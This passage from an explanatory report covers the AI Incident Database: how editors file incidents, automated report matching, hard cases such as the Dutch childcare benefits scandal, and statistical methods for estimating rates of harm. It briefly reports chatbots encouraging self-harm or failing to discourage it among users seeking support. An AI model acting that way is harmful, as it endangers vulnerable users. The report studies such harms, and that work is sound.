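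Incident 1192 shows how much a product may change in a short time. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report in the record, an amended lawsuit alleges that OpenAI twice loosened ChatGPT's rules for discussing suicide in the year before the boy died. OpenAI then had another year to change the product before the death in Lebanon. The record on Tesla's phantom braking concerns a surge in complaints that people linked to the introduction of Tesla Vision, the company's camera-based system.

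An editor could use the product's name to decide whether two events involve the same system. The name is easy to find, but this would treat most of ChatGPT's history as one system. Going by the exact version would be more accurate, but outsiders seldom know it, so few events would qualify as variants. A better test is probably whether an update changed anything that contributed to the harm. A new choice of voices would not make ChatGPT a different system under this test, but a new rule about suicidal users might. However, the test mostly repeats the condition about causes, and the company often holds the evidence.

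For the safety datasets, editors should record the date and version of each variant wherever they can, because developers would presumably most want to know about a failure that persisted after an update.

### Matching reports by machine

Software might reduce some of the editing work that prompted the idea of variants. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested programs that take the title and text of a new report and rank existing incidents by how well they match, so that an editor could choose from a shortlist. The researchers used an October 2024 snapshot of the database with the issues removed, which left 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. They trained the models on three-quarters of the data, validated them on an eighth and tested them on the remaining 475 reports.

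They compared four approaches. BM25, a standard search formula, looks for words that the report and the incident share. A second version adds search phrases that a language model generates. Cross-encoders read a report and an incident together and score the pair. Sentence transformers convert each text into a list of numbers, so that a program can measure how close two texts are in meaning. The table gives the share of test reports for which the correct incident appeared near the top of the ranking:

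| Method | Correct incident in top 3 | Correct incident in top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 58.4% | 66.6% |
| BM25 with generated phrases | 70.4% | 79.0% |
| Best cross-encoder | 66.6% | 83.7% |
| Best sentence transformer | 98.2% | 99.0% |

With titles alone, the best model's top-three score fell to 77.2%. As the training data grew, performance improved less consistently than Russo and colleagues conclude. The top-three score rose from 92.1% with 571 training reports to 95.3% with 2,855, but dipped to 88.3% in between. The top-ten score was 97.5% with either amount of data.

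The results are impressive but probably overstate how much the tool would help an editor. Every test report belonged to an incident already on the list, so the program never had to recognise a new event. Editors also write the incident descriptions from the reports, so where an incident has only one report, the program was in effect matching a text to its own summary. Russo and colleagues leave testing the tool in the editors' workflow to future work.

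The study is about duplicate coverage, not variants. Russo and colleagues explain what a variant is, but then confusingly use the word for their 475 test reports, each of which covers an event already in the database. A true variant is a different event. Given a news story about the death in Lebanon, a program that looks for similar texts might well rank Incident 1192 first. That result would mislead an editor deciding where to file the story, but it would help one looking for related incidents to link.

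The editor would still have to compare the systems, causes and harms. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss causal mechanisms and system features that a report does not state explicitly, and the variant rule depends on both. The AI Incident Database already suggests similar records automatically, with mixed results. For Incident 1192, it suggested records of a wrongful detention over a rental car, a security robot that rolled over a child in a shopping mall and a computer program that dismissed an employee.

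## Cases that the three categories do not settle

Some incidents are hard to file even for editors who know the rules well. Paeth and colleagues searched more than 750 incidents in the database for ones that "stress" the editing rules and grouped them by the kind of difficulty they posed. Their review, published in April 2025 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, also examined how well the database's two main taxonomies worked for such cases. The CSET AI Harm Taxonomy, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts harms by type. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy (GMF) records what a system was for, how it worked and which technical faults may have led to the harm.

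Paeth and colleagues picked incidents for their difficulty, so their review cannot show how common such incidents are. They call their grouping tentative, and an incident can belong to several groups. One difficulty is multiplicity, the problem that variants were meant to solve. The others concern timing, harm to society as a whole, and facts that outsiders cannot establish.

### Harms with no clear start or end

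The main example of unclear timing is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, sometimes over tiny mistakes, and ordered them to repay their benefits. One of its algorithms treated dual nationality as a risk factor. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Paeth and colleagues note that it is unclear when the algorithm became part of the process, so the incident has no definite beginning. It has no obvious end either, because the damage to families outlasted the accusations.

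The AI Incident Database's *Incident 101*, on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, has a single date, 1 September 2018, with no explanation. This may be when the story broke, since Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) places the first publicity in 2018. But one report attached to the record describes a mother who received a demand in 2012 for repayments going back to 2008, and another counts 26,000 wrongly accused families since 2013. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), an article about a parliamentary inquiry, says the tax office stopped parents' benefits between 2004 and 2019. Anyone charting AI incidents by year using this date would put the whole scandal in 2018.

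Atherton and McGregor now give editors an order of preference for dates. For a continuing harm, editors should use the day it first occurred, such as the "earliest documented discriminatory decision", and use the date of the first public report only if no better date is available. They can add a note to explain a doubtful choice. By this standard 2018 is too late, but to correct it an editor would have to identify the first accusation the algorithm influenced. A single date also doesn't show how long the harm lasted.

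Paeth and colleagues were also unsure whether to treat such a scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. Disinformation campaigns raise the same question. The editors had created one record for Russia's use of AI to erode Western support for Ukraine, and another for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. Under Atherton and McGregor's 2026 guide, a campaign and one of its events can both have records if the campaign is a bounded episode and the event has, say, a date, victim or consequence that makes it worth looking up separately. The same report can support both records, and the editor links them as related incidents. Editors should not create a record for every post or target.

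The rule makes individual events easier to find. It might also let an editor record one Dutch family's case with its own date, if a source showed that the algorithm had played a part. But the rule makes counting harder, because a deepfake that belongs to a campaign now appears in two records, and a total will include it twice unless somebody checks the links. The rule is also little help when nobody knows where a campaign begins and ends.

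### Harm to society as a whole

Incident 348 concerns YouTube's recommendations around the 2020 US presidential election. In *Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden*, Bisbee, Brown and colleagues (2022) had people follow a series of recommended videos. Those who doubted the election's legitimacy received an average of 12 recommendations for videos about election fraud, compared with 4 for those who did not, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics.

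*Incident 348* lists the sceptical users as the harmed party. Paeth and colleagues are less sure that the recommendations directly harmed these users. They see a danger to society if the polarisation of political discourse counts as a harm in itself. They write that the database uses this broader definition of harm and indexes such cases as incidents, although they are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare.

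Atherton and McGregor, who both co-wrote the review, set a narrower rule in 2026, under which an aggregate study or a statistical disparity is an issue unless it identifies particular events. The YouTube finding looks very much like a statistical disparity. But the 2026 guide still lists social systems among the things that AI can harm, so the two positions are closer than they seem. Harm to a society can count as an incident, but only if the editor can point to an event.

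An editor could argue that Incident 348 meets this condition, since the researchers observed particular recommendations to particular people on one platform. The evidence of harm is weaker, because the figures show what YouTube recommended but do not prove that the recommendations changed anyone's beliefs. On a strict reading, the 2026 rules probably make the case an issue. The database still lists it as an incident, and Atherton and McGregor want editors to clean up old records in planned projects, not piecemeal.

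Reclassifying it as an issue would create another problem. An issue is a harm that "has yet to occur or be detected", but a disparity found in a study has already been detected. Paeth and colleagues consider harms of this kind "among the most pressing to rigorously identify", yet the database would file them alongside attacks that nobody has tried outside a laboratory. Atherton and McGregor treat some aggregate claims as issues only until somebody can identify the underlying incidents, but a harm that shows up only across thousands of people may have no such incidents.

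### Facts that outsiders cannot establish

Paeth and colleagues distinguish information that is unavailable from information that is unattainable. A company may know which version of a model it was running when an editor does not. But if someone has deleted the logs, even the company may be unable to find out what happened. The answer to the but-for test is also unattainable, so judging causation always involves some guesswork.

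Amnesty International attributes the Dutch scandal to harsh rules, rigid interpretations of the law and obstruction of legal procedures, among other failings. Paeth and colleagues accordingly write that the false accusations were "in part" due to the algorithm, but the editors titled the record *Dutch Families Wrongfully Accused of Tax Fraud Due to Discriminatory Algorithm*. A family on the list could hardly know whether an official would have picked them without the algorithm. Later consequences are even less certain. DutchNews.nl's *Over 1,100 children of childcare benefit victims taken into care* (2021) covers removals between 2015 and 2020, but the national statistics agency said more research was needed to tell whether all of them resulted directly from the accusations.

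The GMF taxonomy uses confidence labels to handle uncertainty. An annotator marks a fact about an incident, such as its technical cause, as "known" or "potential", keeps the passage that supports it and explains the reasoning. Other experts can later upgrade or downgrade the label. This is an improvement because researchers can leave guesses out of an analysis. But a label on a technical fault does not show whether the harm would have happened without the system, and the taxonomy is a poor fit for deepfakes, which usually involve no fault. The taxonomy also covered only a quarter of the incidents in the review.

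Atherton and McGregor suggest adding a brief note to a record when the evidence of AI involvement comes from one source. If later reporting undermines that evidence, the editors may have to reclassify the incident or remove it.

Companies could fill some of the gaps. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points to a draft European code of practice under which developers would report the chain of events behind a serious incident and analyse its root cause. Such reports would help with facts that are merely unavailable, but Paeth and colleagues expect some information to be missing even where reporting is compulsory.

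Annotators may also disagree about facts in the sources. CSET separates tangible harm, which people can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which they cannot observe directly. Two annotators can read the same article and disagree about whether an intangible harm occurred or only might have. The taxonomy's developers reduced such disagreement by repeatedly refining their definitions, examples and procedures, but did not eliminate it. Paeth and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement partly to annotators' different cultural and personal experiences. They give no agreement scores, so it is hard to tell how much the refinement helped.

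Older classifications also remain after the rules are revised. The Dutch record lists two versions of the CSET taxonomy. The YouTube record has neither, and a machine produced its only classification, which uses a scheme from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

### Criticism from outside

In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) investigated whether policymakers could use the database to learn about harm to workers. The database had no filter for workers, so in August 2024 Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents and searched their 3,545 reports for seven terms, including "hiring", "firing" and "workplace". The searches found reports from 126 incidents, of which Ledford judged 57 to be about AI's effects on labour. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were relevant, compared with 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation". The true total may be higher,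 since the searches would have missed any incident whose reports used none of the seven terms.

Ledford also found that news articles framed the same event differently. After Amazon's recruiting tool discriminated against women, some reports blamed sexist data, while others wrongly described the algorithms as better than human judgement. Ledford concluded that neither this database nor the OECD's monitor was detailed and reliable enough to support labour policy. Ledford relies on examples for the point about framing, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on retrieval. Retrieval is also easier to fix. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to tag harmed people by reusable classes and mention "women job applicants", but their list of preferred terms has no general term for workers.

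Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) argue in *From Incidents to Insights* that the database adopted aviation's focus on avoiding implementation failures, which invites "an implicit emphasis on technical issues as the cause of failure". News reports seldom contain enough technical detail to support learning about technical causes. They therefore used the 962 incidents then in the database to study how companies, victims and lawmakers react.

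Editors had tagged 163 reports, from 48 incidents, as official responses from the organisations allegedly responsible. Richards and colleagues found that 97% of these reports did not meet the database's definition. Many of them described reactions from victims or legislators, or remarks that journalists had obtained from a company. Atherton and McGregor have since widened the definition to include action by regulators, courts and harmed parties.

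The criticism that the database has a technical emphasis is based mainly on its stated aims and intended users, because Richards and colleagues did not count how often its records attribute incidents to a technical fault. The many deepfake incidents are evidence against the criticism, but it fits the GMF taxonomy and the title of the Dutch record well.

### Incident counts and rates of harm

Atherton and McGregor call the database a curated archive and warn that it probably over-represents wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. Researchers should not present its counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of how much people use or encounter each system.

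Gradual harms are especially easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of three databases' records of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on AI rarely produces a single event that anyone could report.

The bias can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI brings in more reports as use grows, but individual failures may attract less coverage as they become routine. It suggests that under-reporting is by far the larger effect. The database held 1,366 incidents by March 2026, according to an MIT tracker cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), but the increase since the editors' review does not show that AI has become more dangerous.

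Readers easily overlook such warnings. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a post on the database's blog called deepfake fraud "now a default business model" and how, four days later, the *Guardian* reported in a headline that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

Abraham and colleagues, who include McGregor, try to make the counts more informative by borrowing methods from disease surveillance. They correct for the delay between an event and its report, divide the number of incidents by a measure of exposure, and adjust for media attention where necessary. They then use statistical rules to assign each month to one of six phases, from no evidence of incidents, through rapid expansion, to rare, controlled harm.

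California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision and the miles they drive, so the database's monthly counts could be checked against official ones. The counts barely tracked each other, with a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match. The two sources put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Some of the mismatch may come from differences in coverage, since the database appears to include Teslas under human supervision and crashes outside California.

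The number of incidents stayed flat while the rate per million miles driven fell. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that more driving rather than greater danger accounted for the incidents. However, the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the evidence for it is weak.

They conclude that experts should make the final judgement. They read the reports themselves and identified Waymo's first recorded collision in California and the arrival and departure of its rival Cruise as turning points. The demonstration is modest because they did not test an independent panel that had not seen the official data. They acknowledge that these were changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how safely each one drove.

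Chatbots have no public equivalent of mileage records, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated exposure from OpenAI's figures. They estimated that US conversations in which people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Total harm therefore grew by about two-thirds, while the risk per conversation fell by nearly half. The estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots and users resemble OpenAI's.

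Abraham and colleagues had no direct measure of exposure to deepfakes, so they used the number of stars that people had given eight deepfake programs on the software-sharing site GitHub. They concluded that the harm had been "endemic and unmitigated" since March 2022. But stars show interest in a program, not how many fakes people make or see. Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify the trend in deepfake scams because their method relies on records of use, and attackers do not disclose what they do or report failed attempts.
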